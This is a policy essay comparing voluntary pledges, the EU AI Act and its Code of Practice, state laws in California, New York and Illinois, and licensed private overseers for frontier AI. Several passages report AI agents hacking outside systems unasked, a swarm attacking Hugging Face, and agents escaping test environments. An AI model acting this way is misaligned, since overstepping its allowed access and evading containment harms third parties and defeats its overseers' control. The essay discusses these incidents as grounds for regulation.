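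The chance of being noticed is the weaker part of reputational pressure. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI's reputation came under pressure only after employees' concerns had reached a newspaper, by which time the damage had happened. A duty to publish audit results would make reputation a much stronger constraint and would take far less time than a licensing system. The accord omits such a duty, which is hard to justify on the administration's own reasoning, because publishing a summary would hardly slow anyone in a race with China.

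Government contracts also give agencies leverage, since an agency can refuse to buy from a company that stops cooperating. But the sums are small for the largest developers. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. For Anthropic, the full amount would be about 2 percent of what it spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Losing that revenue would not by itself keep a company from ending its cooperation, though losing a contract would also embarrass the company and might drive away other customers.

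Existing law can turn some promises into obligations. Tech Policy Press' *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* argued that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could use its authority over deceptive practices to enforce an earlier set of pledges by seven companies. Testing and reporting would generate documents that could serve as evidence. This approach works best against a specific falsehood, such as a company claiming to have hired an auditor when it hasn't, and works badly against a company that did less than it "should" have. The FTC must also want to bring the case. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with harmful uses of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC.

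Companies may behave well under a voluntary scheme if they expect a strict statute to follow its failure. The accord's signatories had little reason to expect one from Washington, since Trump had promised on the same day not to support "guardrails" and Congress was at an impasse. The states and the courts have been more active. OpenAI already faces a class action in California over one of the hacking incidents, and the plaintiffs argue that the model's autonomy is no defence. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A developer thinking of skipping an audit in 2026 therefore faced a greater risk from the California courts than from the task force that oversees the accord.

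## The case for binding law shaped with industry

A company that signed the White House Accord can stop following it as soon as a rival pulls ahead. Supporters of binding law want to prevent this through co-regulation, which the European Union has taken furthest.

The argument begins with competition, which punishes a careful company. If one developer spends an extra month securing a model and its rivals don't, the rivals spend that month signing up its customers. Anthropic has felt some of this pressure. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to help build the next one. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to investors and the race with other developers. So even a company whose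 leader argues for slowing down adopted less than a quarter of the shortest wait he recommended. Part of the gap may be caution about an untried practice, since Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment that may grow longer (Constantin, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, 2026).

When the law requires every developer to spend the extra month, customers gain nothing by switching. Amodei does not trust self-regulation to achieve this, since "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Companies also can't simply agree among themselves to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" without government support, presumably because competition law limits what rivals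 may agree about their products.

People who distrust Amodei can accept this part of the argument. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to giving him or his industry so much power over the pace of AI. But Karpf also thinks that regulation decides which uses of a technology are profitable, and that a few unrestrained companies racing for customers and investors will probably produce the worst results.

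Legislators, however, don't know enough to write the rules alone. If a statute requires only that a developer test its models for dangerous abilities, the developer could run a weak test, without the scaffolding that brings out a model's best performance, and find nothing. To prevent this, someone has to specify how much effort the testers must make and what tools they must give the model. Most of the people qualified to do so are employed by the developers. Co-regulation therefore puts the duty in the statute and leaves the method to a separate document, which outside experts and companies help to write and officials can revise.

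The state keeps the power to demand information and punish violations throughout, so a company that helped write a rule still has to obey it after it becomes inconvenient. Without these powers, a jointly written rule would be a longer and more technical version of the accord.

### The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act became law in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. They apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based. Providers must keep technical documentation, give the businesses that build on their models the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Providers that release a model freely under an open-source licence are exempt from some of these duties.

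Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's order. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the Act's threshold or learning that it will. It may argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can also add models below it.

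A developer in this group must test its model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act sets out these duties in only a few lines. Tests must reflect "the state of the art", for instance, and incident reports must arrive "without undue delay". An engineer could not tell from those phrases whether a test was good enough, or whether a report sent after three weeks was late. The Act leaves such questions to a Code of Practice.

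### How the Code of Practice came about

Drafting began at the end of September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants, including model developers, smaller companies, academics, copyright holders and civil-society groups. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, among them the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and they, not the companies, wrote the text. Participants commented on each draft in writing and in meetings, and the model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs.

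The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final Code on 10 July 2025. That was ten weeks after the Act's deadline and just over three weeks before the duties began. The text changed a good deal along the way. Large-scale illegal discrimination was among the main systemic risks in the second draft, but in the third the chairs moved it to a list of risks that developers need only consider. Civil-society groups objected. The final Code names four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess:

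- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to developers of systemic-risk models. Under the safety chapter, a developer writes down in advance how much risk it will accept and how it will measure that risk. Before releasing a new model, it sends the AI Office a report that applies this framework to the model. It must also bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the developer has searched properly and found nobody qualified.

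The drafting of the Code added specific deadlines for reporting incidents. The Act requires reports "without undue delay", while the Code gives a developer two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach such as the theft of model weights, and ten days for a death. Companies can plan around these deadlines, and a regulator can tell when a company has missed one.

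OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The leading Chinese developers did not sign either.

The Code is voluntary, but a company that refuses to sign it is still bound by the Act. Meta refused, so it has to show by some other means that it meets the same duties. The Commission has warned companies in that position to expect more requests for information. Compliance is simpler for signatories, because the AI Office mainly checks whether they follow the Code. Meta signed the White House Accord fourteen months after refusing the Code. Its two decisions suggest that the accord is less demanding, or at least that Meta expects fewer consequences if it falls short.

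### What the AI Office can enforce

For the first year, the Commission could not fine companies for neglecting their duties. That changed on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now require a developer to hand over documents. If the documents leave doubts, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, using an API or the source code. The Commission can then order the developer to comply with its duties or to reduce a serious risk. As a last resort, it can restrict the model in Europe, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

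The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can incur it by breaking one of the duties, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. The last two grounds matter because developers know more about their models than regulators do, and a company that could safely ignore questions would have little to fear from the rest of the law.

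By early December 2026 these powers were only four months old. Several things limit them. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office has far fewer technical staff than the developers, and a company can challenge a fine in the EU's courts. The duties also apply to models that a company offers on the EU market, so they probably don't cover a model that a Californian developer uses only in its own offices. Many researchers worry most about this internal deployment, which the EU's law does little to address directly.

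### California and New York

Two American states have written narrower laws. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state had opened registration for the largest developers by November, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The legislature first passed a bill with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated a version much closer to California's.

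| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Training compute that triggers the strictest duties | More than 10<sup>25</sup> operations | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | None | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year |
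| Main document | Safety framework and a report on each model, sent to the AI Office | Published safety framework | Published safety framework |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

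Suppose a developer discovers on a Monday that someone has stolen a model's weights. It must report the theft to New York by Thursday, while California's deadline is more than a week later. The same few companies fall under both laws, so in practice they will have to meet New York's deadline. But California sets a shorter limit of 24 hours when an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

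SB 53 goes further on internal deployment than the European rules do. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, which gives the state a second source of information if a summary understates the risks.

The most useful part of SB 53 is probably its requirement that a large developer publish its own framework and then follow it. The state's attorney general can seek a fine if the developer doesn't, so a promise that a company could previously drop without penalty is now a legal duty. But the company still writes the framework, and a cautious lawyer will be tempted to fill it with words like "appropriate" and "where feasible". Neither state specifies how safe a model must be or requires approval before release.

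Anthropic supported several of the state laws but later decided that they did not go far enough. Its June 2026 policy framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, says that AI is advancing too fast for transparency alone to be enough and that governments have to play a larger part.

### When a fine is worth paying

Apart from New York's fine, the numbers in the following example are invented. A developer can gain $40 million by skipping a required safety step and releasing its model a few weeks early. It believes that officials would catch it 20 percent of the time. A fine of *F* therefore costs it 0.2 × *F* on average. The company loses by cheating only if that average exceeds the gain:

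0.2 × *F* > $40 million, so *F* > $200 million.

New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. If a company gains $40 million from a violation and has a 20 percent chance of being caught, the fine costs it $200,000 on average, leaving an expected profit of $39.8 million. Even if it were certain to be caught, it would keep $39 million. A gain of $40 million is a reasonable guess for a large developer, since it would cover less than nine hours of computing and infrastructure at Anthropic's rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026.

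Europe's maximum fine is a much better deterrent for big companies. Three percent of turnover exceeds $200 million once turnover passes about $6.7 billion, and Google and Meta are many times larger than that. For a company with $500 million in turnover, 3 percent is only $15 million, so the maximum fine stays close to its €15 million floor and would not deter this breach. Regulators also rarely impose the maximum, so even a very large company might expect to pay less than the amount calculated to deter it.

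A government can raise the chance of detection instead. If officials caught 80 percent of such breaches, a fine of just over $50 million would be enough. Whistleblowers, outside evaluators and a duty to keep logs are therefore valuable, and may deter more cheating than a larger fine would. But they don't help much when the fine is tiny compared with the gain, as it is in both American laws.

Other costs can make up part of the difference. In the invented case, with New York's fine in place, they would have to exceed $199 million each time the company was caught. Lawsuits could cost that much after a serious accident, particularly if the plaintiffs could show that the company had broken a safety law. Investors could also sue a listed company that had misled them about its compliance, and Anthropic has been listed since November 2026. A bank might cancel its contract. Although these losses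 are large after a disaster, they are fairly small when a skipped test harms nobody, and a safety law has to deter companies from skipping tests even then.

An order to withdraw the model would be more reliable. The company in the example cheats to reach customers early, so taking the product away removes the gain, however rich the company is. The European Commission has this power. The two state laws rely on publicity and modest fines, and are better understood as ways to learn what developers are doing than as ways to stop them.

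The calculation assumes that a company weighs the law like any other expense. Many companies obey more readily because their lawyers, insurers and employees insist on it. But the case for binding law rests on companies that defect when it is profitable, so the penalties must deter them too.

### The developers' own calls for limits

Leaders of AI developers were asking for regulation well before 2026. Amodei, for example, argued for it in testimony to the US Senate in July 2023. In June 2026 he wrote that governments should test frontier models the way they test cars, aeroplanes or drugs, and block or reverse the release of those that fail (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026).

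Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. US Eastern time on 12 September. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right", although he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that developers needed to pace the frontier. That evening Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

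Two developments had changed Amodei's mind about slowing down. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of building the next AI. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

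In his essay, he proposed a three-step plan. First, each developer would give outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, lasting access similar to an employee's. Developers in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Musk, Altman and Hassabis each endorsed the plan in a sentence or two that committed them to very little.

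TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted four days later that nobody had named a model that would be delayed as a result. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* followed on 21 September, calling for common measurements and shared incident-reporting procedures and urging the United States to take the lead.

By the end of November both companies had reported delays. Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its test environment. These delays are some evidence that the companies are sincere. They also support the argument from competition, because each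 company described its caution as a sacrifice and asked for rules that would bind other developers.

On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, the leaders spoke again within hours of one another. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a federal law. Stanton gives their content:

- Developers would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or begin to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
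- Government agencies or licensed outside bodies would test frontier models, and the government could block a release, a training run or an internal deployment.
- Every frontier developer would have to accept embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a new model may help build its successor.
- The law would moderate how fast abilities advance across the whole industry.

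These principles cover training and internal deployment, the stages the government currently knows least about. They would also give officials more power than any law in force in the United States. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for blocking decisions so that officials cannot make them arbitrarily or in secret. He would add export controls on chips and stronger protection of model weights to keep China from catching up during a slowdown.

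In OpenAI's statement of the same day, *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before crossing each threshold. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not specify where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that ignored the limit. These are most of the questions a legislature would have to decide.

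Other companies said even less. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *AI leaders beg* that Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said there was "no path forward without regulation". Trump's adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture. The companies' requests had produced no new federal law in the eleven weeks since September.

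### OpenAI's blueprint and the missing federal law

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on 2 June, before the autumn's appeals, is the fullest proposal from a developer. It recommends that Congress turn what the states have already agreed on into national law, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". The national law would build on SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which adds yearly outside audits. It would require developers to assess severe risks, publish their safety frameworks, secure their model weights and report critical incidents. It would also give legal protection to employees who raise concerns and impose enforceable penalties on companies.

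CAISI would become a permanent body with better pay, classified computers and help from the security agencies. Once it was ready, the most capable models would have to go through a CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not stop the release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

One condition in the blueprint could undo much of this. If CAISI missed a legal deadline for finishing its evaluation, for example because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. A deadline reasonably protects companies from a slow agency, but CAISI's budget covers less than a fifth of what IFP thinks its existing tasks would cost. If Congress made testing compulsory without raising that budget, CAISI would probably miss deadlines often, and the testing requirement would lapse for the models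 that take longest to test.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes a related criticism, that the blueprint presents its duties as a list even though they depend on earlier steps it doesn't state. For instance, transparency reports are comparable only if somebody has first settled how developers should measure the risks. OpenAI says that CAISI should take on new duties gradually and with matching funding. That answers part of the criticism, but it leaves Congress to work out what has to come first.

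OpenAI wants the federal law to override state laws on the same frontier risks, so that companies face one set of rules. This would be a fair exchange for a working federal system. But if the override took effect before CAISI could do its job, the country would lose New York's 72-hour reports and gain evaluations that often weren't finished in time.

OpenAI and Amodei differ most clearly on whether the government should have a veto. The June blueprint gives CAISI none, while Amodei would let officials block even a training run. OpenAI's statement of 30 November moves closer to his position, because requiring developers to prove their safeguards before crossing a threshold means little unless someone can reject the proof. The statement does not say who would have that power.

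Senators were working on a similar problem in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that combined a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws, so each side would have had something to offer the other. By 29 September, the day of the White House Accord, the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the November elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

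Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, tried to get his AI Safety Board bill through the Senate by a faster route, which works only if no member objects. The bill would have required safety testing before the release of new models. *Warner says AI safety can't wait* (Belmore, 2026) reported on 24 September that he planned to ask the Senate to pass it that day. A Republican objection blocked it, though two of Warner's other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency, did pass the Senate (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Warner had already answered the usual objection in an interview, saying that the US can strengthen AI safety without losing the race to China (PBS News, 2026, *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety*).

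The objection shows how easily a bill can be stopped by the quick route, but it is weaker evidence of whether a majority would support compulsory testing. That may soon become clear, because Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027 and their Senate leadership has promised to make AI a top priority. President Trump could still veto a bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expected a veto and thought a bipartisan approach unlikely. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful, because she thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of doing nothing.

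### Rules that can change

The strongest practical objection to all these laws is that they write early guesses into law, such as the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. When negotiators settled on it in 2023, it was just below what OpenAI had needed for GPT-4, so it covered only the largest models. Developers have since trained much larger ones, and a model can now exceed the threshold while being well behind the frontier. Better training methods also let a developer reach dangerous abilities with less computing power, so the threshold may cover too many harmless models and still miss a dangerous one.

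Supporters reply that a law can fix the duty and leave the threshold adjustable. The Commission can change the EU threshold by delegated act, a short procedure that requires no new law, though the European Parliament or the member states may object. It can also designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. The Code of Practice is even easier to change, and the AI Office is supposed to review it at least every two years. California's law is less flexible. The state's Department of Technology will recommend new definitions each year from 2027, but the legislature has to enact them.

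OpenAI's proposed measure of progress towards superintelligence shows why flexibility is useful. According to Constantin, the company would use perplexity, which measures how accurately a model guesses the next words in a passage. OpenAI regards it as its closest equivalent to an IQ score for models. Perplexity may be a good measure in 2026, but it may stop tracking danger once developers train their models to lower the score, or once most of a model's power comes from the tools around it. If a statute named perplexity, the measure would stay in force until Congress acted again. Congress could instead require an agency to set and review a capability threshold, and the agency could then drop perplexity when it stopped working.

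Even flexible rules take a long time to write, though. The first Code of Practice took more than nine months. At its 2025 pace, OpenAI would release about 15 notable models in that time. Revising the code should take less time than writing it did, provided that the agency has enough technical staff to notice when a rule has stopped working. Otherwise the agency has to wait for companies to report the problem, and they have little reason to report that a rule has become too easy to meet.

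## The case for private overseers licensed by government

An agency that can't hire enough engineers to check developers could license private organisations that can. These overseers would write technical standards, test whether developers meet them and certify those that do. Officials would set the goals and supervise the overseers, which should be a smaller job than supervising the developers directly.

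*What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, by Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Freedman, argues for this division of work. Officials lack the technical knowledge to turn a public demand for safe AI into a workable test. Companies have that knowledge, but when they regulate themselves, they also decide how much risk everyone else must accept, without any authority from voters. A private overseer could pay what developers pay, because the federal salary cap that limits CAISI would not apply. Elected governments would still decide which risks are unacceptable. Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, helped develop the idea, and Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes laws based on it.

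### Ball's scheme

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) develops the idea in detail. Dean Ball was then a fellow at Fathom and at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre.

Under Ball's scheme, a legislature would set up a commission to license the overseers. At the federal level, its members would include officials such as the director of NIST, along with outsiders appointed by Congress and the president. The commission would judge whether applicants are technically competent and independent of the industry, and could license as many as qualify. It couldn't write rules for developers itself, because Ball fears that it would gradually expand its mission or give in to political pressure.

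Each overseer publishes its own safety and security standards, and developers apply to the one they prefer. The overseer certifies the company and audits it once a year. Ball thinks regulating individual models works poorly because developers change them almost weekly. Oversight of the whole company can also cover its research practices and the models it uses only internally.

Taking part is voluntary, but developers that do so receive a safe harbour from tort liability, which means that injured people can't sue them for damages when someone else causes harm by misusing their models. If a fraudster used a certified developer's model to empty a pensioner's bank account, the pensioner could sue the fraudster but not the developer, even if a more careful company would have blocked the fraudster's requests. Ball compares this to the telephone network, whose operators don't pay for frauds that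 people commit by phone. Without a safe harbour, he argues, juries with no expertise would write the first real safety standards for AI, and one bad ruling could set the American industry back by months.

A developer loses the protection by acting recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. The protection also doesn't cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, so the victims of a model that escaped from a company's test environment, as several did in the summer of 2026, could still sue. Civil rights and consumer protection laws would continue to apply. Ball also suggests milder versions, such as a cap at $500 million of property damage, or a rebuttable presumption, under which a court assumes that the developer took reasonable care unless the evidence shows otherwise.

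If a developer breaks an overseer's standards, the overseer can withdraw its certificate. If the overseer is negligent, the commission can revoke its licence, and all of its customers then lose their protection from lawsuits. Ball imagines two developers, A and B, that both choose the most lenient overseer. When one of B's models causes a disaster and the commission revokes the overseer's licence, A is exposed to lawsuits too. A therefore has a reason to avoid lax overseers.

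### Regulatory markets and the bills that followed

Ball credits much of this to *Regulatory Markets* (2023) by Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They also want several licensed regulators to compete on cost and quality, but they would require every company in the market to choose one. Ball's scheme is voluntary, so a reckless developer could stay out and risk being sued.

Fathom calls its proposed overseers independent verification organisations (IVOs). The government would name the outcomes it wants, such as on biological risk or child safety, and IVOs would compete for licences to verify that developers achieve them, using tests the IVOs design and run themselves. Hadfield and Freedman expect demand for verification from large customers and from insurers, which could charge verified developers less. A bill in Ohio would also give verified developers a rebuttable presumption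 of reasonable care. Virginia has enacted a law ordering a study of licensing, and its legislators may consider a full bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

California has gone furthest, with SB 813, a bill that Fathom sponsored. The March 2025 version offered much more protection than Ball's scheme. Certification would have been a defence against any claim for injury or property damage, except where the defendant had acted intentionally. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff, describes a company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software, puts its cars on the road anyway and kills a pedestrian. Under the bill, the family could have sued neither the company nor the developer. The staff also pointed out that Fathom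 hoped to become a certifier, and that certifiers would have audited their own independence.

Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption. By the summer of 2026 the bill no longer included the presumption. It now proposed a state commission that would write minimum and advanced safety standards, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and its standards. BSA, a trade association for software companies, welcomed the change but still opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the amended bill on 9 September, along with a companion law, AB 1405 (StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes both).

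The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to write the criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). No developer has to hire one. In a lawsuit, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) explains that, from January 2029, AB 1405 will bar unregistered auditors from doing audits needed to comply with state law. OpenAI supported both laws.

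California therefore kept the licensing but dropped the reward that was supposed to attract developers. The Consumer Attorneys of California, a lawyers' group, argued in 2025 that courts could already consider a company's compliance with good standards, so the clause on lawsuits probably adds little. However, the worst feature of the original bill is gone, which matters because developers could choose between a strict and a lenient overseer.

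### Choosing between a strict and a lenient overseer

The numbers in this example are invented. Two licensed overseers offer the same certificate, and the developer pays the fee. The strict overseer charges $5 million and demands extra tests, which delay a release and cost the developer $40 million in sales. The lenient one charges $3 million and accepts the tests the developer has already run. The chance that someone will misuse the model and cause $3 billion of damage is 1 percent under the strict overseer and 3 percent under the lenient one.

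With a full safe harbour, the developer does not pay for that damage, so it chooses the lenient overseer, which costs it $3 million, over the strict one, which costs $45 million. Only a few companies train frontier models, and the strict overseer could not survive losing many of them, so it waives a test for one customer and shortens a review for another. The lenient overseer then relaxes its own demands to keep its advantage. Standards can fall this way without bribery, through concessions that may each look reasonable, until the licensing commission would notice a further drop.

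Without the safe harbour, the developer also has to consider the damage, which averages $30 million under the strict overseer and $90 million under the lenient one, so the strict overseer becomes cheaper. In this example, the protection that persuades a developer to join the scheme also removes its best reason to choose a careful overseer. Real courts are less exact than this, as Ball would point out, and a certified developer would still care about its reputation, but the conflict between the two aims is serious.

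The table gives the developer's average cost under several arrangements.

| Arrangement | Strict overseer ($ million) | Lenient overseer ($ million) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour, no remedy | 5 + 40 = 45 | 3 | Lenient |
| No safe harbour | 45 + 30 = 75 | 3 + 90 = 93 | Strict |
| Safe harbour, officials re-inspect one developer in five | 45 | 3 + 0.2 × 250 = 53 | Strict |
| Safe harbour, overseer pays for all the damage | 45 + 30 = 75 | 3 + 90 = 93 | Strict |
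| Safe harbour, overseer has only $50 million to pay with | 45 + 0.5 = 45.5 | 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 | Lenient |

Random re-inspection works here because a developer that fails it loses $250 million, perhaps because it must withdraw its model until it passes. With a one-in-five chance of re-inspection, any loss above $210 million would be enough. Public inspectors would need to examine only a few developers a year, but they would need the skill to recognise a weak audit.

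If the overseer is liable for accidents, it has to add the expected damages to its fee, so lenient certificates become expensive. This fails when the overseer is a small firm that would go bankrupt instead of paying. The law would have to require overseers to carry enough insurance to cover the accidents they are meant to prevent, and insurers may not offer it.

Alternatively, the government could assign an overseer to each developer. Overseers could then no longer win customers by being lenient, but they also couldn't win them with cheaper or cleverer testing methods, so assignment gives up much of the competition that Ball wants. A commission could restore some of it by assigning more developers to overseers whose work passes re-inspection by officials.

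Ball's own remedy, revoking an overseer's licence, depends on whether the commission would be willing to use it. If one lenient overseer had certified four of the six largest developers, revocation would expose all four to lawsuits at once. The commission would be under heavy pressure to choose a milder penalty, and developers would know this when they chose their overseer.

### Rating agencies, Boeing and accountants

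Credit rating agencies had similar incentives before 2008. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) recognised a small number of agencies, and the companies that issued bonds paid them for ratings. Rules for banks and other investors favoured highly rated bonds, so an issuer needed a high rating more than an accurate one. It could also show a planned security to several agencies and hire the most generous. The official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of those given the top rating in 2006.

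American lawmakers then tried two of the remedies from the example. In May 2010 the Senate voted for a public board that would assign agencies to new securities of this kind, but the final law ordered a study instead, and the SEC never adopted the assignment system. The law did make agencies liable as experts for ratings that issuers included in certain offering documents. The agencies refused to let issuers include their ratings, new offerings stalled, and the SEC's staff quickly allowed issuers to leave them out. An AI overseer facing billions of dollars in liability might also refuse to certify anyone.

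The Boeing case is more about the supervisor than about competition. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorised some Boeing employees to approve parts of the company's aircraft on the agency's behalf. Flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Investigators for a House committee found in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the software from the FAA. In an internal survey from 2016, 39 percent of the authorised employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

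Employing overseers at a separate firm would be safer than Boeing's arrangement, since a developer could not fire or promote them. But a firm that earns half its income from one developer is not much more independent than an employee. The FAA lost track of what it had delegated despite having thousands of safety staff and decades of experience, and a new AI commission would begin with far fewer people. Private overseers can reduce the number of experts a government needs, but it still needs some who could do the audits themselves.

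Hadfield and Freedman prefer the example of FINRA, a private body that oversees American brokerage firms under the SEC's supervision. FINRA is a good precedent for delegating oversight, but not for letting regulators compete for firms, because brokers generally have to join FINRA and can't choose a more lenient rival.

Financial auditing is probably the closest parallel. The Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron, as proof that a single fraud can destroy an auditor. That threat did not stop Andersen from approving Enron's accounts. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a public board that inspects samples of auditors' work and by banning auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. In 2023 the board's staff found serious deficiencies in about 46 percent of the audits they reviewed,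 although they deliberately include risky ones. The reforms have reduced auditors' conflict of interest but not removed it, because companies still choose and pay their auditors.

### Illinois's compulsory audits

Illinois has taken the opposite approach to California, requiring audits without licensing the auditors. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, became law in July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call the yearly audit the act's main advance on the laws of California and New York. The audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028 and applies to developers above the same size thresholds as in those two states. The penalties match New York's.

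The Act has several rules on who may do the work:

- Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other.
- The developer pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result.
- The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or hiring experts in the safety of frontier models.
- The audit report must disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it.

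These rules would stop a developer from hiring one of its own investors as its auditor or paying a bonus for a clean report, but not from replacing a strict auditor with a lenient one the next year, because the developer chooses its auditor and the Act doesn't limit how often it can switch. The Act also doesn't expressly forbid an auditor from selling safety advice to the same developer. A firm that earned $20 million a year from such advice would have a strong reason to go easy on the developer in its audit. The Act requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which may include the accountants' rules against this, but a court might have to decide.

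The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the Act, including the safety framework the developer wrote for itself, but doesn't have to judge whether that framework is any good. If a developer promises only a weak test for biological weapons and then runs it properly, the auditor can honestly report that the developer has complied.

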